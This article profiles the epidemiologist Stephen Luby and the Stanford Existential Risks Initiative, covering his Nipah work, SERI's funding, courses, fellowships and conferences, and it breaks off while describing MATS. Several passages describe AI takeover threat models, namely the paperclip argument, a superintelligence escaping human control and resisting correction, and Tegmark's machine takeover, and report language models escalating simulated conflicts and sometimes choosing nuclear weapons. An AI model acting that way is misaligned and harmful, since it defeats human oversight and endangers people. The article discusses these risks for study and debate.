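# Stephen Luby and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

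## Luby's career and the founding of the initiative

Stephen Luby is a physician and epidemiologist at Stanford University who has worked for much of his career on infectious disease in South Asia. In May 2020, he and Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) with a group of Stanford students. SERI is a university programme on threats that could end human civilisation. Luby and Edwards were already teaching a first-year course called Preventing Human Extinction when they started it.

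An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby described such a collapse as one in which people lose their science and art and few can still read. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of worldwide disaster, including disasters from which humanity would recover. Early coverage of SERI conflated the two terms. The Stanford Daily said the initiative aimed to prevent global catastrophic risks, but described these as threats to civilisation or to the whole species, which is much closer to the meaning of existential risk.

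AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it does not. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It steers students towards careers that might reduce large risks. Many of SERI's first students and much of its money came from the movement.

### Career and Nipah research

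According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), Luby traces his interest in extinction to his childhood in Omaha, Nebraska, the site of an air command base that he considered particularly vulnerable to Soviet nuclear missiles. In Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, published that spring, he recalled wrestling with existential risks for years, which led him in medical school towards infectious disease and global public health.

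Five years later, in The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stephen Luby, winner of Stanford's highest teaching award* (2025), he emphasized something different. He recalled that he enjoyed philosophy as an undergraduate but saw few practical careers in it, and chose medicine because it would let him "do things that could make a difference in the world". The gap in health between the United States and poor countries troubled him, and he turned to epidemiology because working on a whole population has more effect than working on single patients. The two accounts are compatible, but he gave the first while reporters were asking him about a course on extinction, which may have influenced how he told it.

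Luby's biography at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law lists a philosophy degree from Creighton University, a medical degree from the University of Texas Southwestern, a residency in internal medicine at Rochester, and training in epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He ran an epidemiology unit at the Aga Khan University in Karachi for five years, and he worked on childhood diarrhoea in the CDC's branch for foodborne and diarrhoeal diseases. Immediately before Stanford, he spent eight years at icddr,b, an international health research centre in Bangladesh, where he directed the Centre for Communicable Diseases. He was also the CDC's country director for Bangladesh.

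He joined the Stanford faculty in 2012, according to Stanford's *Stephen Luby*, which puts his Bangladesh years at roughly 2004 to 2012. Stanford's own pages rule out the order given in the newspaper's 2025 profile, which has him joining Stanford before moving to Pakistan and Bangladesh. *Stephen Luby*, a profile by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, highlights three lines of work: how handwashing affects disease in low-income countries, how unsafe injections help spread hepatitis C, and how Nipah virus is transmitted in Bangladesh.

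Luby's field research comes closest to catastrophic risk in his work on the Nipah virus. Fruit bats carry the virus, and Jordan (2018), in *5 Questions*, put its death rate at up to 70 percent, with no vaccine and no cure. People in Bangladesh catch it by drinking fresh date palm sap that bats have licked, because the bats' saliva occasionally contains the virus. Luby connected this with farming, which turned the bats' forests into fields and led them to look for food elsewhere. Many strains can also pass from person to person, and Stanford researchers showed that the virus contaminates hospital surfaces.

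Luby described two ways Nipah virus could cause a pandemic. A strain that spreads efficiently between people might already be circulating among bats, though he and his colleagues had not identified one. Or the virus might acquire a mutation that brings more of it into the respiratory tract, and every human infection selects for virus that can survive in people. Since nobody can predict the next pandemic organism or vaccinate everyone against it in advance, he wanted better surveillance of human cases and better infection control in the hospitals of low-income countries, which involves supplies, staff behaviour and accountability. He also wanted vaccines and drugs, but few people catch Nipah, and until shortly before the interview few funders had put money into a vaccine. According to Luby Lab's *Pandemic Prevention*, his group is now preparing protocols for vaccine trials in Bangladesh and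 following people who survived the disease.

Luby's work on Nipah largely explains why an epidemiologist would take up extinction risk. He had spent years on a virus that kills most of the people it infects but has so far spread poorly among them, and he had to ask what would make it spread more easily. Nipah arises in nature, though, and Luby and Edwards attribute the extinction risk from disease mainly to engineered pathogens.

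Most of his other work has little to do with extinction. He has helped to make brick kilns in Bangladesh burn less coal and has studied the lead compound that traders add to turmeric. One recent project relates to both interests. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reported that Luby is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farming and could also provide food in a global shortage. Stanford gave him its highest teaching honour in 2024. In *Stephen Luby Awarded the Walter J. Gores Award*, the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) praised his courses on global health, environmental research and planetary health. It did not list the course Preventing Human Extinction, and the newspaper's profile of him as a prizewinner does not mention the subject. Existential risk seems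 to be a fairly small second occupation for him.

### From a course to an initiative

The course was Luby's idea. He thought that a leading university, which trains future leaders, ought to teach students to take these risks seriously. In the summer of 2017, looking for a partner, he wrote to Edwards and asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Edwards agreed within half an hour. "I had never met him, I knew nothing about him," he told The Stanford Daily.

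Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) dates Edwards's involvement to 2018. The first message was more likely sent in the earlier year, because Edwards remembers reading it before he left Michigan, and CISAC's *Paul N. Edwards* dates his return to Stanford to 2017.

Edwards, who calls himself "an apocalypse guy", came to the subject from the history of technology. He earned a doctorate in History of Consciousness at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1988, and taught at Stanford for most of the 1990s, including two years in the computer science department. In *The Closed World* (1996) he examined how computers, military strategy and the cognitive sciences shaped one another during the Cold War. He moved to the University of Michigan in 1999 and wrote *A Vast Machine* (2010) there, a history of the data networks and computer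 models behind climate science. From 2018 to 2021 he was one of 234 lead authors of the physical science volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Sixth Assessment Report, according to Stanford's *Paul Edwards*. Between them, the two teachers had professional knowledge of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Neither had made a career in research on AI, the fourth threat on their syllabus, though Edwards had written about computers as a historian.

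They first taught the class in spring 2019, as part of a first-year programme called Thinking Matters. They expected about 40 students and almost 100 came, Stanford News reported. The second class, in spring 2020, was about as large. It met during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they did not regard as an extinction risk.

Luby said that the interest surprised him and Edwards, and that it led two outside groups to approach them. These were the student group Stanford Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the same movement, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He remembered the first approach only vaguely, saying that someone from effective altruism had written, "maybe Kuhan". He was referring to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student group's president, who went on to help design SERI and its summer programme. The Stanford Daily amended its article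 two days after publication to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not connected Luby and Edwards with Open Philanthropy's funding.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant in December 2019, five months before SERI existed. Its *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records an award of $250,000 for Luby and Edwards to expand their activities with student research and a speaker series, which were two of the main things SERI offered when it opened.

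SERI launched on 15 May 2020 under Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, where Luby is a senior fellow. It was an alliance of four partners: the Program in Science, Technology and Society (STS), which Edwards directed; CISAC, where both founders were fellows; Stanford Global Health; and the local effective altruism community. Luby and Edwards co-led it. That June it had about 20 undergraduate members, some of them former students of the course and some members of Stanford Effective Altruism.

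The Stanford Daily described SERI in June 2020 as having grown out of the course, which is accurate for the two teachers. Jeyapragasan saw work against extinction as a natural extension of effective altruist thinking, and on that view SERI gave an existing student movement a home in the university. Both descriptions seem fair, because the faculty supplied the course and the academic standing, while students did much of the work on the first summer programme and a foundation sympathetic to them paid for it.

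### The money

Open Philanthropy's second grant, six times the size of the first, gave SERI $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to January 2021 in its record *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. A third grant, of $630,000 for general support, followed in November 2023. Open Philanthropy categorized it as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

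The three awards from Open Philanthropy total $2.38 million, less than the $2.9 million it gave Stanford for a single project to measure the cybersecurity skills of AI agents. Other funding was modest. By June 2022, EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* recorded $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, both grantmakers close to the movement. No later direct grant has come to light. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed only the $1.5 million and $630,000 awards as grants to SERI (the first grant went to Stanford University, before SERI had a name).

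Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts. In 2021 SERI was looking for $100,000 a year towards his salary and about as much again for a postdoctoral fellow, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Founders Pledge recommended SERI as a way to build an academic field and a supply of trained people, but conceded that any effect would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. The endorsement adds little independent evidence, because Founders Pledge relied on research by Open Philanthropy, which had also given it grants.

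### Who leads SERI now

SERI had two directors for its first five years. In November 2025 Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS) announced in *The Wire* (2025) that Edwards was stepping down as its director. He was also retiring from Stanford, and his new post is Distinguished Professor at a research institute of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, according to the STS *Alumni Newsletter* (2025).

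In November 2026, *Our People*, the online staff list of Stanford's Center for AI Safety, still named Luby and Edwards as SERI's co-directors. It also still named Edwards as director of the STS programme, a post he had left a year earlier, so it is poor evidence that he was still co-directing SERI.

Luby's continuing role at SERI is clearer than his title. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* shows him representing SERI in the closing session of its symposium on 3 April 2026. His laboratory works in partnership with the initiative, according to Luby Lab's *Existential Risks*, which lists the proceedings of SERI's 2024 conference among the lab's selected publications. But the eight appointments in his CDDRL biography do not include SERI, and Feder, quoting him in August 2026, described him as having "cofounded" it. Luby appears to have led SERI since Edwards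 left, probably as its only remaining faculty director, although Stanford's 2026 programme gives him no title beyond the initiative's name.

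## What Luby argues about human extinction, engineered pandemics and AI

Luby gave his fullest known public account of extinction risk in a Stanford lecture on 13 February 2019, shortly before he and Edwards first taught their course. He titled it "Can our collective efforts avert imminent human extinction?" and answered yes. The abstract, preserved in Meetup's *Can We Avert Imminent Human Extinction?* (2019), listed five things that could end the human species by 2100: nuclear war, pathogens made for bioterrorism, cheap autonomous weapons, the collapse of the Earth's living systems, and superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

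### The 2019 lecture

Luby saw three possible outcomes by 2100, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What's likely to cause human extinction*. Humans could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and leave a limited number of people alive, or society could thrive. The school's account gives no probabilities.

Luby based his argument on several graphs with the same shape. Human population stayed almost flat for most of history, then rose almost vertically from the industrial revolution onwards. Technology changed little for thousands of years, and then germ theory, telephones, aeroplanes and the internet arrived within a few centuries. He said environmental destruction followed the same curve, and that "without a thriving biosphere, there is no human future".

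The graphs are good evidence that the present is unlike the past, so humanity's survival so far is weak reassurance. They are much weaker evidence of how the period will end, because the same technology curve includes both the dangerous inventions and germ theory, which has saved a great many lives. Luby's argument about extinction therefore depends more on particular technologies than on growth in general. He told The Stanford Daily in 2020 that he did not think humans could destroy civilisation until they had nuclear arsenals. He treats synthetic biology and AI, which came later, as further ways to do it.

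Luby thought universities were better placed than other institutions to respond. Governments tend to be short-sighted, non-governmental organisations tend to be short of resources, and companies have no incentive to protect humanity. Universities have experts in many fields, a commitment to working across them, and a steady supply of young people with new ideas.

Luby seems right that universities have the means to study the problem, but his argument is less convincing about their ability to solve it, because they cannot sign arms control treaties or regulate laboratories. Universities also share the resource problem he saw in non-governmental organisations, since SERI depended mostly on one foundation.

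### The argument as taught

*Preventing Human Extinction*, the spring syllabus by Edwards and Luby (2020), lists 19 lectures. Each man gave seven alone, they shared four, and a guest gave one on fiction. Edwards covered nuclear war, the environment and the behaviour of complex systems. Luby covered natural disease, synthetic biology, AI (in two lectures), cognitive biases, whether extinction matters, and how to make daunting problems tractable. The syllabus is good evidence of what Luby thought students should consider but weaker evidence of what he concluded, because teachers often assign readings they disagree with.

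In one lecture, Luby asked whether it matters "if humans go extinct sooner rather than later", and he assigned authors who approach the question differently. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value in their own lives depends on their confidence that others will live after them. Jason Matheny argues in the journal *Risk Analysis* that even a small reduction in extinction risk can be worth its cost, because so many people could live in the future. By his reasoning, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people and leaves the rest to rebuild. Luby's own public answer is more personal and doesn't commit him to either theory. "I think humanity is all right," he said in 2019, adding that he was willing to "lean in" to protect its future.

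### Cognitive biases and "silver buckshot"

Much of Luby's teaching concerned why people fail to take extinction seriously. He emphasized three habits of mind.

Availability bias is the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes readily to mind. A nuclear winter and a world eight degrees warmer are hard to picture, and Luby told Stanford News that academic papers do little to help. He and Edwards therefore assigned fiction, including David Mitchell's story "The Siphoners", to make such futures easier to imagine. In his own talks on pandemics, Luby had always gone back to the influenza of 1918 as the most salient event, and he expected COVID-19 to replace it. One student, Brooke Swain, said that because the class was living through a pandemic, it didn't have to spend long proving that the threat existed and had more time for policy.

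Optimism bias leads people to expect that things will turn out well for them. Luby and Edwards addressed it by assigning a chapter on overconfidence from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Short-term bias leads people to favour the near future over the distant one. Luby addressed it by assigning part of a review article on how imagining future events changes people's choices between now and later. That research gives some support to his use of stories.

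This part of the argument has two problems. First, a vivid story makes a scenario easier to recall whether or not it is likely, so fiction can lead people who neglected a risk to exaggerate it instead. Second, an explanation of why people might underrate a danger is not evidence that the danger is large. Luby seems to have been aware of at least the second problem. He asked how anyone could predict low-probability, high-consequence threats, and he and Edwards gave a joint lecture on forecasting that began from "profound epistemological uncertainty".

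In the 2019 lecture Luby had also warned against searching for a panacea. In the course, he and Edwards made this point by contrasting a silver bullet with "silver buckshot", their phrase for many partial remedies used together. Luby blamed popular films for some of the silver bullet's appeal. He said most of them are about heroes, while "these are deep societal problems, and we need to work collectively".

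Edwards gave the main lecture on silver buckshot. He and Luby returned to it near the end of term, along with "no-regrets solutions", measures worth taking even if the feared disaster never comes. Luby's lecture on tractability included an article by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that cities, regions and other bodies can make progress on climate change without waiting for a single global agreement.

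The silver buckshot approach suits problems like climate change, where every tonne of carbon avoided helps a little. It also suits pandemics, because surveillance, hospital hygiene and vaccines each stop some infections that the others miss. But it doesn't help decide which remedies deserve the most money, and it is harder to apply to threats where a single failure could be irreversible. Luby describes superintelligence as close to that kind of threat.

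### Engineered pandemics

Luby did not count COVID-19 as an existential risk because he used a very strict standard. Short of extinction, the worst cases in the course were ones with "no hope of recovery". The class compared the new coronavirus with two earlier disasters that humanity as a whole survived: the bubonic plague, which emptied entire European cities, and the Old World diseases that devastated the peoples of the Americas.

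Luby and Edwards ranked engineered disease above natural disease as an existential threat, but Luby did not dismiss natural disease. In Stanford Report's *Stanford epidemiologist discusses a little-known virus*, the interview about Nipah, he listed HIV, tuberculosis, measles and smallpox among the emerging infections that had done humanity the most harm. His first lecture on disease in 2020 also included "troubling natural scenarios".

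They did not explain their reasons to Stanford News, but Luby gave most of them in a 2019 lecture. He said that CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, could help eradicate diseases, but that someone could also use it to make bird flu airborne. Bird flu, like Nipah, has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but has spread poorly between people. In nature, a virus like this causes a pandemic only if chance mutations make it more transmissible. A person with the right tools could repeatedly try to make that change on purpose.

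The argument also depends on price. For the lecture on synthetic biology, Luby assigned a *Science* article about Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, and a *New York Times* article about amateur gene editing. He asked students how anyone might counteract "low-cost, widely available threats". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, which other states can monitor. The astrophysicist Martin Rees made the same comparison to Feder in 2026. He said that a lone person in a laboratory could create a pathogen, and that he worried about how to remove the risk "without intrusive surveillance".

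On motive, Luby said, "There's no shortage of sociopaths," but his argument does not need many of them. Luby gave no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose a million people could make a dangerous pathogen and one in a million wanted to. There would be one likely attacker. If the technology became cheap enough for ten million people to use, there would be ten, even though people were no more malicious than before. People with such motives have existed. In CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, Edwards pointed to Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who hoped to provoke a nuclear Armageddon that only a few of the faithful would survive.

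Aum Shinrikyo is also the best-known evidence for a serious objection, because the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its attempts to use biological weapons still failed. Work with pathogens takes practical skill that people mostly learn in the laboratory from others who already have it, and written instructions leave much of it out. The poxvirus case does not answer the objection, because professional researchers did that work. It showed that the cost had fallen for experts. The number of people who could do such work may therefore be growing much more slowly than the price of DNA is falling.

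AI might weaken this objection if it could stand in for an experienced colleague. Specialists have taken the possibility seriously. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Paris workshop that gathered expert views on the new problems where AI meets biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) covers a June 2025 meeting in Washington that examined where advances in the two fields might open new routes to deliberate misuse. But the objection depends on how far a beginner with an AI system would get in a real laboratory, and expert judgement gathered at such meetings cannot settle that.

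The objection applies most strongly to the scenario of a lone amateur. It applies much less to a trained scientist with bad intentions, or to a small group that recruits one, so Luby's argument would survive if limited to those cases.

### AI

Luby's central claim about AI in 2019 was that a competent machine could threaten humanity simply by being indifferent to whether people survive, even if it wasn't evil. He asked his audience to imagine a machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, which might turn all living matter into paperclips. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Luby's emphasis on competence over malice closely follows *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, a required text in the course.

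The example is deliberately silly, but the reasoning is simple. A very capable machine pursues a goal that doesn't include human welfare, and people and the things they need to live are useful material for achieving it. The machine then destroys them as a side effect, much as a builder destroys an anthill without having anything against ants. Critics can dispute several steps. A real system might not pursue one goal without limit, it might never gain enough control over the physical world, or its makers might notice the problem and switch it off.

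Luby took up some of these doubts in his two AI lectures in 2020. The first, on 4 May, covered the risks of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), the prospects for an AI with general abilities, whether an AI can have goals at all, and how superintelligence might come about. The second, a week later, covered the possible outcomes of superintelligence, myths about it, and what to do. It also included the point that there may be "limited opportunity to learn from experience".

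That last point matters most for someone with Luby's background, because people in public health learn from past failures. One of his students described COVID-19 as a test of preparedness for a much deadlier pandemic, which implies that there will be time to do better. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might prevent anyone from correcting it, so people might have no chance to recover from the first serious mistake or learn from it. Researchers can first study the mistakes of weaker AI systems, but it is hard to know whether those lessons would hold for a far more capable one. The syllabus does not record how Luby answered that question.

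Accounts of the course describe the AI threat differently. Stanford News called it "malevolent uses" of AI, while The Stanford Daily used the word "uncontrollable" in May 2020 and "misaligned" in June. Malevolent use requires a person who uses a working tool to do harm, but a misaligned system, as in the paperclip argument, can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

The readings covered both. For the first lecture, Luby assigned articles on autonomous weapons and on China's ambitions in AI. For the second, he assigned Tegmark's story of a team that secretly builds a superintelligence, along with sections of the book where the team uses it to seize power and where the machine itself takes over. Each reporter may have described only one part of the course.

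Luby also signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". A later copy lists him as a professor of medicine in infectious diseases at Stanford. The list gives no dates for individual signatures and stayed open to new names, so he may have signed after the release. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation verified signatories by email or personal contact.

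Luby's signature is good evidence that he thinks extinction from AI is a real enough possibility to deserve the same level of attention as pandemics, the subject he knows best. It does not show how likely he thinks extinction is, how soon he thinks it might come, or what he thinks governments should do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same sentence while their companies were building the technology, so it cannot be read as a call to stop building it. The organisation kept the statement short to open up discussion of severe risks that people found difficult to raise.

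In answers that CISAC published in 2024 about SERI's 2023 conference, Luby discussed much less exotic harms. He said new technologies might leave people without the skills to find work. Influential AI systems might distort people's sense of reality, manipulate their behaviour and spread prejudice, and artificial experiences might become more engaging than real ones. He was partly summarizing a session that others had led, so these remarks do not show that he had changed his mind about superintelligence. Luby, an epidemiologist, added that all these problems had psychological and public health effects.

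AI is also less prominent in some recent descriptions of his work. The Luby Lab page on existential risks lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism, other threats from biotechnology, and climate change, but not AI. The lab's selected publications include papers on AI, but other researchers are the lead authors. Stanford Report (2026) described the course as examining climate change, nuclear war and pathogens. These descriptions are too short to show that Luby has lost interest in AI, but he has said far more in public about disease.

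### Resilience and the bioreactor

In the same answers for CISAC, Luby said that very different disasters could do similar damage by disrupting trade. More than eight billion people depend for their health on local, national and international trade, which depends on trust and coordination. Several of the risks could break that trust, and communities would then run short of energy, water and food, even far from the original disaster.

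By spring 2026, Luby had added to the course a book by Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past societies, and Kemp spoke in one of Luby's lectures. According to Stanford Report, earlier collapses stayed within one region, but global connections have since removed that insulation. This shifts some attention from what starts a catastrophe to whether people can still get food and water afterwards.

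Luby was similarly practical when he talked to Feder in August 2026. "There are many steps we can take to reduce threats," he said, and he spoke of "huge technical agendas" for working out how to lower the risk. He gave the methane bioreactor as an example.

The process uses methanotrophs, bacteria that consume methane. According to Stanford Report (2021), operators grow them in a chilled, water-filled tank and feed them pressurized methane, oxygen and nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus. The bacteria multiply into a protein-rich mass that can replace fishmeal. Some companies already do this with natural gas from pipelines. Luby's colleague Craig Criddle, an environmental engineer, argued that gas from landfills, wastewater plants and oil and gas sites would be better because it would otherwise escape into the atmosphere.

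The plan is to try it in Bangladesh. The country's waste sector emits more than 2,000 tons of methane a day, according to the Stanford Human and Planetary Health Initiative's *Transforming Methane into Fish Feed*, and imported raw materials make up more than half the cost of producing fish feed there. The aim, according to Luby Lab's *Methane to Fish Feed*, is simple, modular reactors suited to local conditions, which would cut emissions and lower the price of feed.

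The project is a fair example of a no-regrets measure, since cheaper feed and less methane would be worth having even in a century without a catastrophe. It could also help during a nuclear winter that ruined crops, because the bacteria live on methane and could in principle keep growing without sunlight. Luby told Feder that his team would first have to make the reactor efficient and profitable.

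That condition is hard to meet. The team has built only a laboratory-scale reactor, and the next step is to build a larger one to test whether the process works and pays for itself. A working plant would also need power, nutrients and gas, and some of these supplies might fail in the kind of breakdown Luby describes.

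## The initiative's courses, fellowships, conferences and the MATS programme

Luby and Edwards's course covered nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI, and they built SERI around the same four threats. Its fellowships and conferences have covered all four, but its teaching has moved towards AI. The largest programme that began inside SERI, ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), trained people only for research on AI alignment and became independent in 2023.

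### Courses

The first offshoot of the class Preventing Human Extinction was a track called "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions" in Stanford's Science, Technology and Society major. Edwards told The Stanford Daily that the track was broader than the class. It also covered disasters that threaten many people but not the whole species, such as a large Bay Area earthquake or genocide.

SERI's own teaching later became narrower. SERI's *Courses* lists four courses taught by its professors and postdoctoral researchers, and three are about AI. Max Lamparth teaches an introduction to AI safety, which covers why it is hard to make even existing systems reliable, and an introduction to AI governance. Anna Ferl teaches a course on how AI changes people's relationship with machines and who holds power as a result. The fourth course is Preventing Human Extinction. Edwards is still named as one of its teachers,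 so the list probably dates from before he retired.

SERI also recommends three courses by other Stanford teachers, on biosecurity, the law and policy of AI, and nuclear strategy. Together, the seven courses touch on most of the threats in the original class, but none is mainly about climate change, which was Edwards's field.

SERI's courses may lean towards AI more because of staffing than because of any decision about which risk matters most. In 2021 SERI wanted new coursework on both synthetic biology and misaligned AI, according to Founders Pledge, and the postdoctoral fellow it hoped to hire would teach one or two courses. Postdoctoral researchers tend to teach what they study, and Lamparth studies language models. The AI courses followed, but SERI still refers students to a class run by someone else for biology.

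### Summer fellowships

SERI's first project was a summer research programme for Stanford students. It planned to fund 10 to 20 projects in 2020, each with a $7,500 stipend and a mentor. The programme ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August. Jeyapragasan said that scores of students applied and that climate change was the most common topic they proposed. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. That seems too high, since $1 million would have paid for 133 stipends. No count of the students who took part that year has been found.

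The programme grew quickly in its second year, to about 70 participants. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was not running its own summer fellowship in 2021, and its researchers helped SERI instead. SERI kept the programme online and opened it to applicants worldwide, according to *Summer research internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021). Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for stipends to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship*. At the 2020 rate, the grant would have covered 28 of the participants.

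The nine projects in SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* were spread across topics almost as evenly as the original syllabus. Three concerned AI, including one on how a machine could work out the goals of several people who act imperfectly. Two concerned biology, one of which modelled a global outbreak of a hypothetical bird flu that passes between people, the kind of virus Luby had warned about in his 2019 lecture. Another project designed balanced diets from foods that people could still produce if something blocked most sunlight, as smoke would in a nuclear winter. The rest dealt with changing ecosystems, nationalism and nuclear risk in India, and treaties to slow technology races.

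In 2022 SERI moved the fellowship to Berkeley, California, and offered places in AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change. Applicants from abroad could join only remotely. By 2025 SERI had again limited the programme to Stanford students, according to its *SERI Summer Fellowship*.

SERI still runs the fellowship, and for summer 2026 it offered fellows $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time research on campus, only $500 more than six years earlier. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* showed 164 active applications. Fellows meet a mentor every week, attend seminars and finish with a poster and a presentation.

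### Conferences

SERI held its first conference online on 17 and 18 April 2021. The speakers advertised in *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* included Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, a well-known book on existential risk; Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO; and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Students did almost all the organising, and more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended.

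Like the first, the second conference, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was online and drew its best-known names from effective altruism. *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* advertised the philosopher William MacAskill, Russell, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor whom the organisers introduced as the world's richest person under 30. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed nine months later.

The third conference, in April 2023, examined how one risk can amplify or reduce another. The keynote speakers included Luby, Edwards, Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Luke Kemp and the political scientist Daniel Deudney. More than 40 others gave papers or joined panels, according to SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*.

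SERI's published proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, contain 19 papers besides the introduction and conclusion. Edwards wrote one, on whether climate change is ungovernable, and Luby wrote none. Several papers cover only one subject, such as bias in AI systems or how to teach biosecurity.

Florian Jehn's paper is the best example of what the combined approach can add. Jehn works for ALLFED, a non-profit that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. He asked how today's environmental policies would affect the survivors of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. As Edwards summarized it for CISAC, governments want farmers to cut their excessive use of nitrogen fertiliser, but after a nuclear war artificial fertiliser might be unavailable, and the surplus nitrogen could help crops grow. Slowing climate change could also make the cold of a nuclear winter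 worse.

This is a poor reason to keep polluting, because pollution is doing harm now and the war may never come. But it complicates the idea of no-regrets measures. A policy that looks harmless to people who study one disaster can make another worse, and specialists who never meet are likely to miss this.

SERI published *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* in 2025 and then switched to a smaller event format. Its one-day symposium on 4 April 2025 had speakers from the Bay Area. According to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025*, the theme was the risks that arise from the interaction between global problems and the policies meant to reduce them.

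The symposium of 3 April 2026 was about emerging technologies. The timetable that CISAC published shows how the organisers divided the day:

| Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|
| AI (geopolitics; effects on society) | 90 |
| Biodefence (politics and economics; practical solutions) | 75 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 45 |
| Public perception of strategic risks | 45 |
| Energy and the environment | 30 |
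| Opening talk by Stuart Russell on emerging technology | 30 |

Russell is an AI researcher, so AI probably took up about two hours of a little over five. Nuclear weapons had about 90 minutes if the session on strategic risks is counted, since its speakers were three scholars of nuclear weapons and security. Climate change was the favourite subject of SERI's first applicants, but it had at most half an hour, in a session with the energy engineer Mark Jacobson. This is partly because of the theme, as climate change is not an emerging technology.

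The 2026 sessions mostly covered one risk at a time. No session title paired AI with biology, or nuclear war with food, though speakers may well have connected the risks. Hearing about several catastrophes in a day is useful, but the 2023 conference had addressed the harder question of how they interact.

### Research

SERI's main research on interactions between risks is the *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, led by Trond Arne Undheim, who was a research fellow there. A cascade here is a series of disasters in which each one helps cause the next. Undheim wrote five scenarios of the future and tested them with a survey and focus groups. The study invited organisations, experts, practitioners and activists who worked on future risks or innovation to take part.

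Undheim (2023) reported in *Scenarios 2075* that the respondents worried most about technology, especially biotechnology and AI, and above all about the two combined. People who volunteer for a study of future risks probably worry about them more than most people do, so the survey is reasonable evidence of what interested specialists fear but weak evidence of how large the dangers are.

In a later paper, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) matched 19 indicators of growth or decline to the five scenarios and projected the economic effects to 2075. They then recombined the indicators to estimate what would happen if several shocks multiplied one another. Such projections can show whether a scenario is internally consistent, but they depend heavily on assumptions about how one shock contributes to the next, and there are few past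 global cases to check those assumptions against.

Much of the other research associated with SERI is about AI. Luby Lab's page on existential risks lists 14 selected publications, six of which mention AI or language models in their titles. Most of the six are by Lamparth, Undheim, the political theorist Dan Zimmer and their collaborators. Five of the titles link AI to another subject on SERI's agenda, such as military decisions, synthetic biology or nuclear winter. In this respect, the research follows the combined approach more closely than the listed courses do.

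One of the six, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), is an experiment in which language models played the governments of eight invented countries in simulated crises. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The result was a sensible warning against handing such decisions to the models of that time. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current one would escalate.

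### How MATS began

MATS started as a six-week trial in late 2021. Its organisers wanted more people to work on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. They thought there was a gap between finishing an introductory reading group and doing research as a job, and they hoped to fill it with mentoring, money and a community.

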